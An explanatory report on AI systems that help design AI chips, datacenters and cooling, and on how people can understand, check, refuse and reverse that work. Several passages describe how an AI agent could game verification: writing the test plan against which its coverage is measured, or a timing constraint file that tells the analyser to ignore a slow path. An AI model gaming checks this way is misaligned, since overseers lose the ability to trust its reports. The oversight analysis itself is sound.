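# Overseeing AI systems that design the chips, power and datacenters for their successors

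## How are AI chips and datacenters designed, and what does oversight of that work mean?

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips called accelerators, which operators install by the thousand in datacenters with their own power supply and cooling. For most of the history of computing, people designed this equipment with the help of conventional software. AI systems now also arrange circuits on chips, write and test design code, adjust cooling equipment and help engineers plan electricity grids. Developers will use some of the resulting equipment for a *successor system*, meaning a later AI model trained or run on infrastructure that an earlier AI system helped to design or operate.

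Whether people can oversee an AI system's part in designing chips and datacenters depends a good deal on who does each step of the engineering, what they check, and how late someone can still reject a design.

### From specification to installed chip

Jalapeño, a recent accelerator, is a useful example because its makers have published who did what. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced it in June with the chip company Broadcom and said that OpenAI's own models had sped up parts of the design. The chip is for running finished models (inference) rather than training them. OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out (the release of a finished design to the factory). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from the first hiring and get about sixteen months.

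Chip design begins with a specification. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) splits the route from idea to volume production into thirteen steps. In the earliest steps, planners set targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which chip designers trade off against each other. Architects then divide the chip into blocks, give each block a share of the area and simulate how the whole chip would perform. OpenAI's engineers did this for Jalapeño, starting from how OpenAI's models move data and serve requests. The check at this stage is a forecast, which managers use to decide whether to approve or stop the project.

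Designers next write the RTL (register-transfer level), the code that states what a chip's circuits do at each clock step. Wong and colleagues put the custom share of this code at 20 to 30% in most modern designs of this kind, with blocks licensed from outside firms making up the rest. Verification engineers test the code by simulation, feeding it millions of random but legal inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a reference model. For selected blocks they also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a stated property for every permitted input. The proof software runs out of capacity on large arithmetic circuits, so simulation has to cover the full chip. Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70% of project effort. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects, puts it at about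 half of project time. Once the tests have met their coverage targets and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL.

Once the RTL is written, EDA (electronic design automation) tools do most of the work of turning it into a layout and checking it. Three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold over 85% of the market for these tools, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). A synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools place the gates on the chip and route the wires. After each conversion, engineers run an equivalence check to confirm that the circuit still behaves the same. Broadcom supplied what OpenAI calls the silicon implementation of Jalapeño, though the announcement does not specify exactly where OpenAI's work stopped and Broadcom's began. EDA vendors can also contribute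 more than layout tools. For AMD's MI455X, an accelerator with 320 billion transistors, Synopsys (2026) lists packaging software, memory-interface technology, simulators, formal verification and emulators, which are machines that imitate the chip so that programmers can start work before it exists.

Sign-off is the final set of checks and approvals before a design goes to manufacture. Engineers confirm that the layout contains the same circuit as the netlist, that every signal arrives on time, that power reaches every transistor, and that the layout obeys the geometric rules of the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. The foundry supplies these rules, which can fill a manual of more than a thousand pages, but even its closest customers never see its manufacturing recipe, according to Wong and colleagues.

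After tape-out, the foundry makes masks (the patterns through which light prints each layer of the chip) and then the wafers. TSMC made Jalapeño on its 3nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Foundries sometimes find problems at this stage and report them to the design team, All About Circuits notes. Wong and colleagues' figures for fabrication range from eight weeks to four months. Engineers then put the first chips on test boards, probe their signals and run samples at high temperature, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to expose early failures.

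The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. In its 2026 survey, Siemens EDA found that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. These figures are engineers' own reports, and the sample leans towards processors and accelerators, which makes it more relevant to AI chips. The study does not establish why the rate fell.

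A server maker builds working chips into machines, and Celestica did the board, rack and system work for Jalapeño. At this stage, engineers test the chips, drivers and operating system together under realistic loads. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, describes the chip as still in production qualification, with installation due to begin by the end of the year.

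### From site to working datacenter

A datacenter goes through a similar sequence, but with different trades. The developer, which may be the AI company, a cloud provider or a specialist landlord, chooses a site and looks into flood risk, water, fibre routes and permits. Local authorities approve or refuse the plans. The schedule often depends on how soon the site can get power. The utility or grid operator does an interconnection study, an engineering analysis of whether the grid can safely take a new power plant or large load, and may require new lines or a substation before it agrees to connect the site.

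Electrical engineers design the power supply from the substation to the rack, including batteries and generators for outages, and check that a fault in one part will not shut down the rest. Mechanical engineers size the cooling for full load on the hottest day they expect. Dense accelerator racks increasingly need liquid piped to the chips. Network engineers lay out the switches and fibre that let thousands of accelerators work on one model, then test the links for speed and errors.

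Datacenters, like chips, are tested before use, in a process called commissioning. A team, often independent of the builder, starts up each piece of equipment and then tests the whole site. It loads the electrical system with heaters that stand in for servers, cuts the outside power supply, and checks whether backup power and cooling take over. The servers also run trial workloads before the operator makes them available to users.

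### What an overseer needs to be able to do

Oversight of an AI system in this work means the ability to understand, check, refuse and reverse what the system contributes. Overseers understand a contribution if they can explain what it does and why it is there. They check it by testing it against a standard that does not depend on the system's own account of its work. To refuse it, they need the authority to stop it and enough time to use that authority, which is hard in an industry where, according to Wong and colleagues, a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. They reverse it by restoring the earlier state after the contribution has been adopted.

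People often have some of these abilities and lack others. An engineer can prove that a rewritten circuit behaves like the old one without knowing why the new one is faster. Engineers did not fully understand the chips they worked on before AI arrived, either. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) notes that no single engineer can keep all the variables of a modern chip in mind. Licensed blocks and the foundry's secret manufacturing process also already hide large parts of any chip from its designers. Chip companies handle this by dividing the work and checking it at each handover. How an AI system changes that arrangement depends on its role.

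An optimizer has one narrow task, such as placing blocks on a chip so that the wires stay short. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such machine-learning tools as working within interfaces, data formats and objectives that people fixed beforehand. The overseer may never learn why the optimizer put a memory block in one corner, but the output is a list of positions, so the overseer can see everything the optimizer did and measure the result with separate software.

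An assistant, typically a language model, drafts code or suggests a fix, and an engineer accepts or rejects the proposal. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) places this at level 2 of its 0-to-4 scale, which is modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. At this level the AI is a consultant and has no authority to carry anything out. A particular person therefore decides on every proposal, though they may not read it carefully.

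An agent removes most of those moments. It receives a goal, picks the steps, runs the tools, reads their output and tries again. This is level 3 on Zang and colleagues' scale, where the AI drives the task and a human monitors. In July, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated an agent that runs the verification cycle from test plan to debugging. The company claims that it reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster than traditional methods, though customers were still evaluating it at the time. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that covers more of the design flow. It turned a plain-language specification of a small processor-based chip into a layout that passed physical sign-off, with no human intervention after the start. Such a chip is far simpler than a commercial accelerator, and a layout is not yet a manufactured chip, but the result shows that the whole path from specification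 to layout can run without an engineer accepting anything in between.

An agent's overseer mainly sees the final output, perhaps with a log that is too long to read. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 115 agent systems, treat chip design as a series of handoffs, each of which can include constraint files, library versions, scripts and test reports alongside the main file. A sound netlist can still fail if its constraint file is out of date. They conclude that success on the producer's side is not enough to decide whether the receiver should accept the work. The Synopsys agent, for example, also generates the test plan, so when an engineer reads that coverage is complete, that coverage was measured against a list the agent helped to write.

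Zang and colleagues respond to this worry by arguing that conventional compilers, timing analysers and rule checkers, not the language model, determine whether a design passes. If a check fails, the agent tries again. Downing (2026) makes the same observation about commercial products in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, writing that the new agents "all answer to older tools". This is a good reply for geometry and timing, because the foundry, not the agent, wrote the rules. It is weaker for function, because somebody must first state what correct behaviour is. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), in *LLMs in Digital EDA*, cite a result in which 44.2% of AI-generated designs that passed their simulation tests then failed a formal equivalence check.

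Youngman and colleagues also ranked 46 published systems and found autonomy rising by 8.8% a year on their scale, while explainability, or how easily one can trace why a system reached a decision, rose by 5.8%. The rankings are their own judgements, so the direction deserves more weight than the figures. They do not think the gap has to keep widening. A coordinating system that recorded each decision and tool call in a standard form could be easier to trace than today's agents, even with more freedom to act. How much an overseer can see therefore depends on the records engineers require a system to keep, as well as on its role.

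### What it costs to take something back

Suppose a chip contains a buffer with room for 16 entries. One line of RTL should raise a "full" signal at the sixteenth entry but mistakenly raises it at the seventeenth. Under heavy traffic, the extra entry overwrites data that the chip still needs.

If an engineer notices this while the RTL can still be edited, they can fix it by changing one number and rerunning the tests. After manufacture, that number is built into the transistors and wires of every copy of the chip, and nobody can edit it. The same error costs more to remove as others build more on top of it. The following table shows this increase, using steps and costs from Wong and colleagues up to the point of installation.

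| When someone finds the error | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|
| While the RTL is open | Edit the line and rerun the tests |
| After the RTL freeze | A formal change order, renewed verification and an equivalence check |
| During layout or sign-off | Rewiring, often with spare gates that designers left in place for the purpose, then the affected checks again |
| After the first chips return | New masks for a few metal layers if the fix is small; for a larger one usually a full set, at tens of millions of dollars, and months of delay |
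| After installation | A workaround in firmware or software if one exists; otherwise restricted use or replacement |

Some datacenter decisions are also much harder to reverse than others. An operator can restore a cooling setting in minutes, but replacing pipes of the wrong diameter requires draining and rebuilding a cooling loop, and a replacement for a badly specified transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

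Replacing a faulty chip doesn't correct what it has already computed. If a developer trained a model on it, somebody has to decide whether to trust that model or train it again. AI infrastructure differs from most other engineering in this respect. OpenAI says the models it serves to users today are helping to improve the infrastructure for future ones. What changes when the system under oversight shapes the machines that developers will use to train and run later systems?

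Oversight may change when an AI system helps design hardware for its successors. A chip takes months to design and months more to make, so the model that contributed to it may be out of service before the first rack is running. The developer may also have to test a successor on hardware that the earlier model helped design. Or little may change, because a circuit that has passed thorough checks is sound whoever designed it, and chip companies have long built on parts that they could not fully inspect. That argument holds only to the extent that the checks are independent of the system that did the design work.

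## Which AI chips have AI systems already helped to design?

Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and AMD have each used AI systems to design parts of AI chips, and several of those chips are already in use. None of the four has had AI design a whole accelerator. In the cases below, people chose the architecture and AI systems worked on parts of the layout or the code. Since 2021, AI systems have gone from arranging blocks on a chip whose logic people had already settled to rewriting the logic.

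| Chip | What the AI system changed | Checks made public | Manufactured? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU v5e, v5p and Trillium | Positions of memory blocks in parts of each chip | Comparison with Google's own layout engineers, using standard tools | Yes | Training and running models |
| Nvidia's Hopper | Structure of adders and similar circuits | Rules that permit only correct circuits, then standard tools | Yes | Training and running models |
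| A later Google TPU | Unneeded bits in one arithmetic circuit | Automated verification, then review by TPU designers | Planned when Google announced the change in 2025 | Not stated for this chip |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Arithmetic circuits and parts of the design process | Lab tests of the finished chip, some with outside analysts present | Yes, as engineering samples | Running models |
| AMD's upcoming flagship GPU | RTL, the code that defines the circuits | Synopsys tools | Changes sent to manufacture | Probably both |

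### AlphaChip and the argument over it

A chip contains millions of small logic gates and some larger components, mostly memories, called macros. Someone has to place the macros before software can fit the gates around them. Poor placement leads to long wires, which waste power and delay signals. Engineers could spend months placing the macros.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, gave the job to reinforcement learning, a method in which a program makes many attempts and learns from the score each one earns. The program places one macro at a time on a grid, starting with the largest. A neural network takes in the netlist and the positions chosen so far, and picks the next position. Once the last macro is down, a conventional algorithm spreads the gates through the remaining space, and only then does the program get a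 score:

score = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

Congestion estimates how many wires need the same space, and density estimates how tightly the components are packed. People choose the weights λ and γ. All three measures are quick estimates, because a full layout run takes hours and the program needs thousands of attempts. Google's team also trained the network on earlier chip blocks so that it would not start from scratch on each new one. In under six hours, it produced placements that the paper, published in *Nature*, rated as better than or comparable to those of human engineers on power, performance and area.

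Google used the method in its tensor processing units (TPUs), the accelerators on which it trains and runs its models. In September 2024 it named the system AlphaChip and reported that the system had placed the macros in 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 blocks of the v5p and 25 blocks of the next chip, Trillium. According to Google, the wires were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in its engineers' placements.

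By then other researchers had failed to get similar results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. Their *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* compared it with other placement methods on public designs. Google's method often did worse than a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that tries random moves and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The team also found that Google's code relied on starting positions from a commercial tool, and that the quick score was a weak predictor of the finished layout's quality. Kahng had written an approving commentary for *Nature* when the original paper came out, but retracted the commentary in 2023. Markov (2024), who worked for Synopsys, a seller of competing software, argued in *Reevaluating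 Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the original comparisons could not support the paper's conclusions.

Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), objected that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too soon, and tested on designs for much older manufacturing technology than the TPU's. The missing pre-training is the most serious complaint, since learning from earlier chips was the main reason to prefer the method over simulated annealing. But Google did not release a pre-trained version for outsiders until 2024, after the San Diego paper.

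Both sides may be right about what they measured. The San Diego results show that competent outsiders could not get the benefit from what Google had published. Google's engineers had their own blocks and far more computing power, and according to the TPU figures, they preferred AlphaChip's placements often enough to use them in three generations of chips. Nobody outside Google can rerun the TPU comparison, because the blocks are trade secrets.

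Specialists disagreed for years about whether AlphaChip was any better than older software, even though it had one narrow task and anyone with the files could score its output. Nobody suggested that AlphaChip had made a chip compute wrongly. Moving a memory does not change the logic in the netlist, and the sign-off tools check whether signals still arrive on time.

### From positions to circuits

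Nvidia researchers used reinforcement learning one step earlier in the design, on the circuits themselves. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that designs a family of circuits that includes adders. A processor can add two numbers with many arrangements of gates, some small and slow, others large and fast. The program starts from a working arrangement and adds or removes one node at a time. Software then repairs the arrangement if the change has broken the rules for a valid adder, and a synthesis tool turns it into gates. The program's reward depends on how the area and delay changed. For a 64-bit adder, the best result took up 25% less area than a leading commercial tool's, at the same speed.

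Nvidia wrote in 2022 that its Hopper generation of chips contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by AI. Hopper's best-known product, the H100, became the standard chip for training large models. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on more than 16,000 H100s. So developers have been training major AI models for years on chips that contain AI-designed circuits.

PrefixRL could produce a large or slow adder, but not one that gave wrong sums, because the repair step ensured after each move that the circuit still added correctly. An AI system that edits RTL freely has no such limit, so someone must check afterwards that each result functions correctly.

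Nvidia has since applied AI more widely. In 2023 it described ChipNeMo, a language model it had trained further on internal design documents to answer engineers' questions, write scripts for EDA tools and summarise bug reports. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* covers a conversation between Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Jeff Dean of Google at Nvidia's conference in March. Nvidia's models now design circuits, verify designs and test layouts. Dally said he dreams of asking a model for a new GPU and going skiing for a couple of days while it does the job, but he acknowledged that this is still far off.

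Google's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) does let language models edit the code. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version a score. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some earlier versions from a database, with their scores, and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
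3. The evaluation function runs the new version, often with cheap tests first so that bad candidates fail early.
4. Versions that do well go into the database, where they can become the starting point for later proposals.

The language model can be wrong most of the time, as long as the evaluation function rejects its bad suggestions. The danger is that the loop will favour any change that raises the score, including one that breaks something the function does not test.

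Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. They had already optimised the circuit heavily, but asked AlphaEvolve to reduce its area and power without changing its function. AlphaEvolve found a short rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

A simple example shows how code can contain such bits. The largest sum of four 8-bit numbers is 4 × 255 = 1,020, which fits into 10 bits. If a designer reserves 16 bits for the result, six of them will always be zero, yet they may still take up wires and storage. Removing them changes nothing about the answer. (Google did not publish the actual circuit.)

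The rewrite had to pass automated verification, and TPU designers then confirmed that it was correct. In May 2025, Google said that it would go into an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues also disclosed that the synthesis tools used later in the design process had found the same saving on their own. The finished chip may therefore have gained almost nothing, but Google had shown that a language model could make a correct improvement to production RTL. The same system also improved how Google schedules jobs across its datacenters.

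Together, Google's publications describe a complete loop from AI-assisted chip design to AI training and back. AlphaChip placed memories in Trillium, the chip Google used to train Gemini 2.0. By 2025, AlphaEvolve had used Gemini 2.0 models to propose changes to chip code, and one of these changes was due to go into a later TPU. The AI contribution at each step was small, and people or conventional tools checked it.

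### Jalapeño

Several figures for Jalapeño's development time are in circulation, including nine months and sixteen months, so it helps to put them all on one timeline.

Shan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that hiring began in the middle of 2024 and that tape-out followed about 16 months later, in November 2025. OpenAI's nine-month figure therefore starts in roughly February 2025, after some seven months of recruiting and early planning. Other accounts count the nine months from the first RTL, which fits those dates and is probably the clearest reading of "initial design". A third figure, under 20 months, runs from concept to first chip and so includes manufacture. In late August, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been working with silicon for only three months, so the first chips must have reached the lab around May 2026. Twenty months before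 that is September 2024, shortly after the first hires.

The figures are therefore compatible, but they measure different periods of work. Two other uses of "nine months" can mislead. The summary line of OpenAI's June announcement gives nine months from design to production, but the main text gives nine months from design to tape-out, and Shan and colleagues expect most production at the end of 2027. They also use "nine months" when discussing their own benchmark results, where it means the time between tape-out and August.

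OpenAI says Jalapeño may have had the fastest development of any high-performance custom chip. It is hard to establish how much of that speed came from AI, because there is no version designed without AI to compare it with. In its August account, OpenAI says its models helped the team explore possible implementations and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. Shan and colleagues accept the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom brought long experience in turning designs into silicon.

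OpenAI's models helped to optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit in more computing power without missing the schedule. Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance cut the area of the matrix engines, which do most of the multiplication in a language model, by 10%, and the area of the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8%. In November, OpenAI reported a 13% reduction for the vector unit, which normally means the same kind of hardware as a SIMD unit. The 8% and 13% figures may come from different versions of the unit or different starting points.

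These percentages apply to individual blocks, not the whole chip. If the matrix engines hypothetically took up 30% of a chip, making them 10% smaller would free 3% of the whole. That space is useful on a chip that is already as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, because any added circuit has to displace another. Shan and colleagues report that the blocks' timing and power also improved, but OpenAI did not tell them the voltage and temperature conditions behind the comparison. Those conditions matter because a circuit that is fast enough at one voltage can be too slow at another.

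The August account does not describe how engineers checked the new arithmetic circuits, but tests of the finished chip provide some evidence that they work. SemiAnalysis staff watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models scored about as well on a set of school mathematics problems as they did on Nvidia hardware. These runs would have revealed a gross arithmetic fault, but they might have missed one that affects only a few unusual inputs, and language models tolerate small numerical errors well enough to hide such a fault.

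Jalapeño exists as engineering samples, and a revised version was already at the factory in August. Shan and colleagues expect the revision to do about 25% more work per watt. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a limited number of systems this year and more in 2027. A second generation was well into development.

Because Jalapeño is an inference chip, OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers for training. Later models will run on Jalapeño but will mostly be trained elsewhere, which fits the weaker half of the definition of a successor system. Training and inference overlap, however, because reinforcement learning for language models spends much of its computing time generating answers, which is inference. OpenAI did not say in its June and August announcements whether Jalapeño will do that work. An inference chip can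 also support engineering by running the models that do it. Jalapeño samples in the lab have run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a model for writing code.

AI also influenced what kind of chip OpenAI decided to build. Every accelerator needs kernels, small programs that tell the hardware how to carry out an operation such as attention. Kernels usually take skilled people a long time to write. OpenAI designed Jalapeño so that AI could write them too. With Codex, its coding agent, the team got good performance in two months from three open-weight models (models anyone can download) that were not in the chip's original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than ones written by human experts.

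OpenAI describes the hardware as clear and predictable to program. Shan and colleagues agree only in part, because in their analysis the cores depend on fetching data from memory before the program needs it, which makes performance harder to reason about than on rival chips. They think this is workable because Codex can search for good kernels with little human help. If they are right, the designers accepted a chip that is harder for people to program because they expected AI to program it. People would then find it harder to take the programming back from AI, even if every kernel were correct.

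### OpenAI's work on AMD's chips

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, extends the approach to AMD's products. OpenAI's models rewrote RTL for AMD, improving power, performance and area by up to 14%. Engineers checked the rewrites with Synopsys tools, and some of the changes have already gone to manufacture. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, links the 14% figure to AMD's next top GPU and says the models are also helping with its new CPUs. According to Ferreira, the work completed a year's worth of chip development in under five months.

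This is a larger step than AlphaEvolve's change to the TPU. Two pieces of RTL can do the same job and still produce different circuits. One may use a single multiplier twice where another uses two, or split a long calculation over two clock cycles so that the chip can run faster. Synthesis tools make many small savings but seldom reorganise a design in this way, so experienced engineers have traditionally done this work. Reorganising a design is also riskier than moving a memory, because a mistake can change what the circuit computes. Equivalence checking is the natural safeguard, but it can only rule out the mistakes that its proof covers.

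The published percentages leave out a lot. "Up to" gives the best result but not the average. PPA covers power, performance and area, so a single PPA figure depends on how someone combined the three or which one they picked. A 14% gain in a block that fills a twentieth of the chip would come to 0.7% of the whole chip. The figures also don't show how many rewrites the engineers rejected, or whether the tools caught any that looked better but behaved differently from the original. Data on rejected rewrites would be more useful for oversight than the 14% figure, because it would show how often the checks were needed.

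In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, and AMD granted it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI's models are therefore improving chips that OpenAI may buy, from a company in which it may own a stake. AMD has its own reasons to check the work thoroughly, since a flaw would reach all its customers. If the flagship belongs to AMD's Instinct line of datacenter accelerators, as seems likely, buyers will use it for both training and inference, which would make it more important than Jalapeño to the question of successor systems.

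OpenAI also tested its models on processors based on RISC-V, an openly published standard for the instructions a processor can execute. In one experiment, the models improved existing RISC-V cores. In another, which measured how much of the whole design job they could do, they designed a core from a specification. OpenAI highlights GPT-6 Astra for this progress.

RISC-V suits such tests because the standard is public and open test programs exist, so outsiders could in principle check a core themselves. In 2023 Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, in *Chip-Chat*, had GPT-4 write the code for a simple 8-bit processor in conversation with an engineer, then had the chip manufactured on an old process. Language models have improved a lot at this kind of task since then. But a processor core is still easier to design than an accelerator, because its specification defines what each instruction must do.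 The makers of an accelerator have to work out what the chip should do, partly by guessing what AI models will look like in three years.

### What EDA vendors sell

Most chip companies will get AI systems for design from their EDA vendor. The first were optimizers, which Synopsys introduced with DSO.ai in 2020 and Cadence with Cerebrus in 2021. Both use reinforcement learning to try out settings for the synthesis and layout tools, which have far more settings than an engineer could explore by hand. By February 2023, customers had used DSO.ai on 100 commercial tape-outs. They seldom say which products these were, so there is no complete list of AI chips with AI-influenced layouts, and the table includes only cases that someone chose to publicise.

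The agents that vendors sell in 2026 take on more of the engineer's work. Synopsys has a five-level scale for its products, from assistants that answer questions to systems that make decisions on their own. (Zang and colleagues use a different scale, so the same level number can mean different things.) In February, Cadence announced the ChipStack AI Super Agent, its counterpart to the Synopsys verification agent. It uses a design's specification and code to build a model of what the design is supposed to do, then uses that model to write tests, run them and propose fixes. Cadence advertises up to ten times the productivity. Siemens offers the Fuse EDA AI Agent, which plans and runs jobs across the company's tools for chips, packages and circuit boards.

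OpenAI joined this market in October 2026. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes a specialised model that will operate EDA tools itself, so that engineers can deliver more sophisticated chips faster.

As Downing observed, the vendors still use their older tools, not language models, to decide whether a design passes. Equivalence checkers, timing analysers and rule checkers follow fixed algorithms, so they give the same result on the same files whether a person or a model produced them. An agent's explanation doesn't change the result, however well argued it is. Foundries also certify particular versions of the sign-off tools for their processes, which gives the vendors an outside standard to meet.

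How much protection this offers depends on who sets up the check. A timing analyser works from a file that specifies how fast the clock runs and which paths to ignore. If an agent writes that file as well as the circuit, the analyser can pass a design that is too slow because the file lists the slow path as one to ignore. Test plans carry the same risk. An agent that operates the tools, as GPT-Synopsys will, has more direct access to these inputs than one that only suggests code. A design team can still protect the inputs by having an engineer write them and giving the agent read-only access. The vendors' productivity figures don't show how many customers do so.

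Commercial ties also complicate oversight. Synopsys supplied the tools for checking OpenAI's rewrites of AMD's code, and it is now OpenAI's partner in building a model for the same kind of work. This doesn't make the checking algorithms less reliable, but because three vendors hold most of the market, a chip company will often buy both the agent and the tools that check its work from one supplier. The company could use a competitor's checker for sign-off. Some companies already run more than one checker, which means paying for extra licences and engineers who know both.

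### Start-ups and Chinese research

The most ambitious start-up in this area is Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini, two of the people behind AlphaChip, announced in December 2025. They want to shorten chip design so much that AI models and the hardware for them can improve each other in quick succession. The company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026. The funding reflects investors' expectations, but a manufactured accelerator would be better evidence that the approach works. Other start-ups have narrower aims. ChipAgents sells agents for writing and verifying RTL, and Cognichip is building a model specifically for chip design.

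Start-ups like these could spread AI-assisted chip design to companies without large engineering teams. More AI developers also want their own chips. Axios reported in August that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had confirmed it was looking into an in-house chip effort.

China has an additional reason to automate chip design. The United States restricted sales of chip-design (EDA) software to Chinese customers for about six weeks from May 2025, which showed how much Chinese designers depend on the three large vendors. The best-documented Chinese work began well before the restrictions, at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023) generated a RISC-V processor in five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without any human-written code for the circuit. The institute had the chip manufactured,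 and it ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 486 from the early 1990s.

The institute's later project, *QiMeng* (2025), combines a language model trained on processor design with agents for hardware and for the software that runs on it. It aims to turn a description of what a chip should do into a finished design without an engineer. So far its manufactured chips are general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators. Google, OpenAI and AMD started from circuits that engineers had written, so they could compare the AI's version with the original. The Beijing team could compare its processor only with the examples of correct behaviour, a difference that matters to an overseer.

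## What does AI do in datacenters, power grids and supply chains?

A chip team can test an AI system's work for months before a factory makes the chip, but some datacenter software acts much faster. Google's cooling system picks new settings every five minutes, and the pumps change speed before anyone reviews those settings.

Outside chip design, AI's work can usefully be divided into planning and live operation. In planning, an AI system contributes to a floor plan, a grid study or a purchase order, and people can review the result before anyone builds or buys anything. In live operation, the system acts before people review its decisions. They set its limits beforehand and step in afterwards if they notice a problem. A system can move from one to the other, as Google's cooling system did between 2016 and 2018.

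### Cooling, from advice to control

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers then remove. The best setting for each machine depends on the others, on the weather and on how hard the servers are working. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE):

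PUE = total energy use of the building ÷ energy use of the computing equipment

Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could discard settings likely to take the site outside its operating limits. All of these were narrow optimizers, and in 2016 they only made recommendations, leaving operators to decide what to do with them. DeepMind tested the system at a working datacenter by switching the recommendations on and off, and reported that cooling used 40% less energy with them on.

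The effect on the whole site was smaller, because cooling is only part of the overhead and overhead is only part of the site's electricity use. DeepMind reported a 15% reduction in total PUE overhead. Suppose a site has a PUE of 1.12, which means it uses 12 units of electricity on overhead for every 100 units on computing. A 15% cut reduces the overhead to 10.2 units, and the site's total electricity use falls by about 1.6%. That still saves a lot of money for a company of Google's size.

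Two years later the system was controlling the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the operators suggested this. They had learned some useful habits from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google removed the step in which a person approved each action. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators had rejected a recommendation, which would help in judging what Google gave up by removing that step.

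Every five minutes, the system takes readings from the site and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions, picks the most efficient of those that satisfy the operators' constraints, and sends it to the datacenter. A separate local control system checks the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI system still breaks a constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state, and conventional rules can take over without a sudden jump in the settings. Operators can switch out of AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI system's.

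Google also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, knowing that this would reduce the savings. Over the first nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency compared with the site's past performance grew from 12% to about 30%. This 2018 figure measures energy per unit of cooling over many months at several sites, while the 2016 figure of 40% came from a test at one site, so the lower number does not mean the system got worse.

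Operators could easily refuse or reverse the system's actions, but they did not always foresee them. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said he was amazed when the system used winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. It made sense to him once he had seen it. But the system makes 288 decisions a day, and operators can't work out the reason for each one, so safety depends mostly on the limits on its actions.

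Other trials suggest that savings vary a lot by site. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that a related method saved 9% and 13% in two commercial buildings, compared with the existing controllers. Meta reported in 2024 that a system it had trained in a simulator cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot at one of its datacenter regions. The approach works, but the best published figure is not a reliable estimate of what a new building would save.

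### A scheduling rule that people can read

In Google's datacenters, a program called Borg decides which machine runs each computing job. A poor choice can strand resources. If a machine has run out of memory but still has idle processors, no further job can use those processors.

Google gave this problem to AlphaEvolve, its system for rewriting code with language models. Novikov and colleagues print the rule it found, which fits into a few lines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is then:

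score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg ranks the machine with the highest score first. The first two terms of the score favour machines with plenty of room, and the last two favour balance, because m/c + c/m is smallest when the job takes equal shares of both resources.

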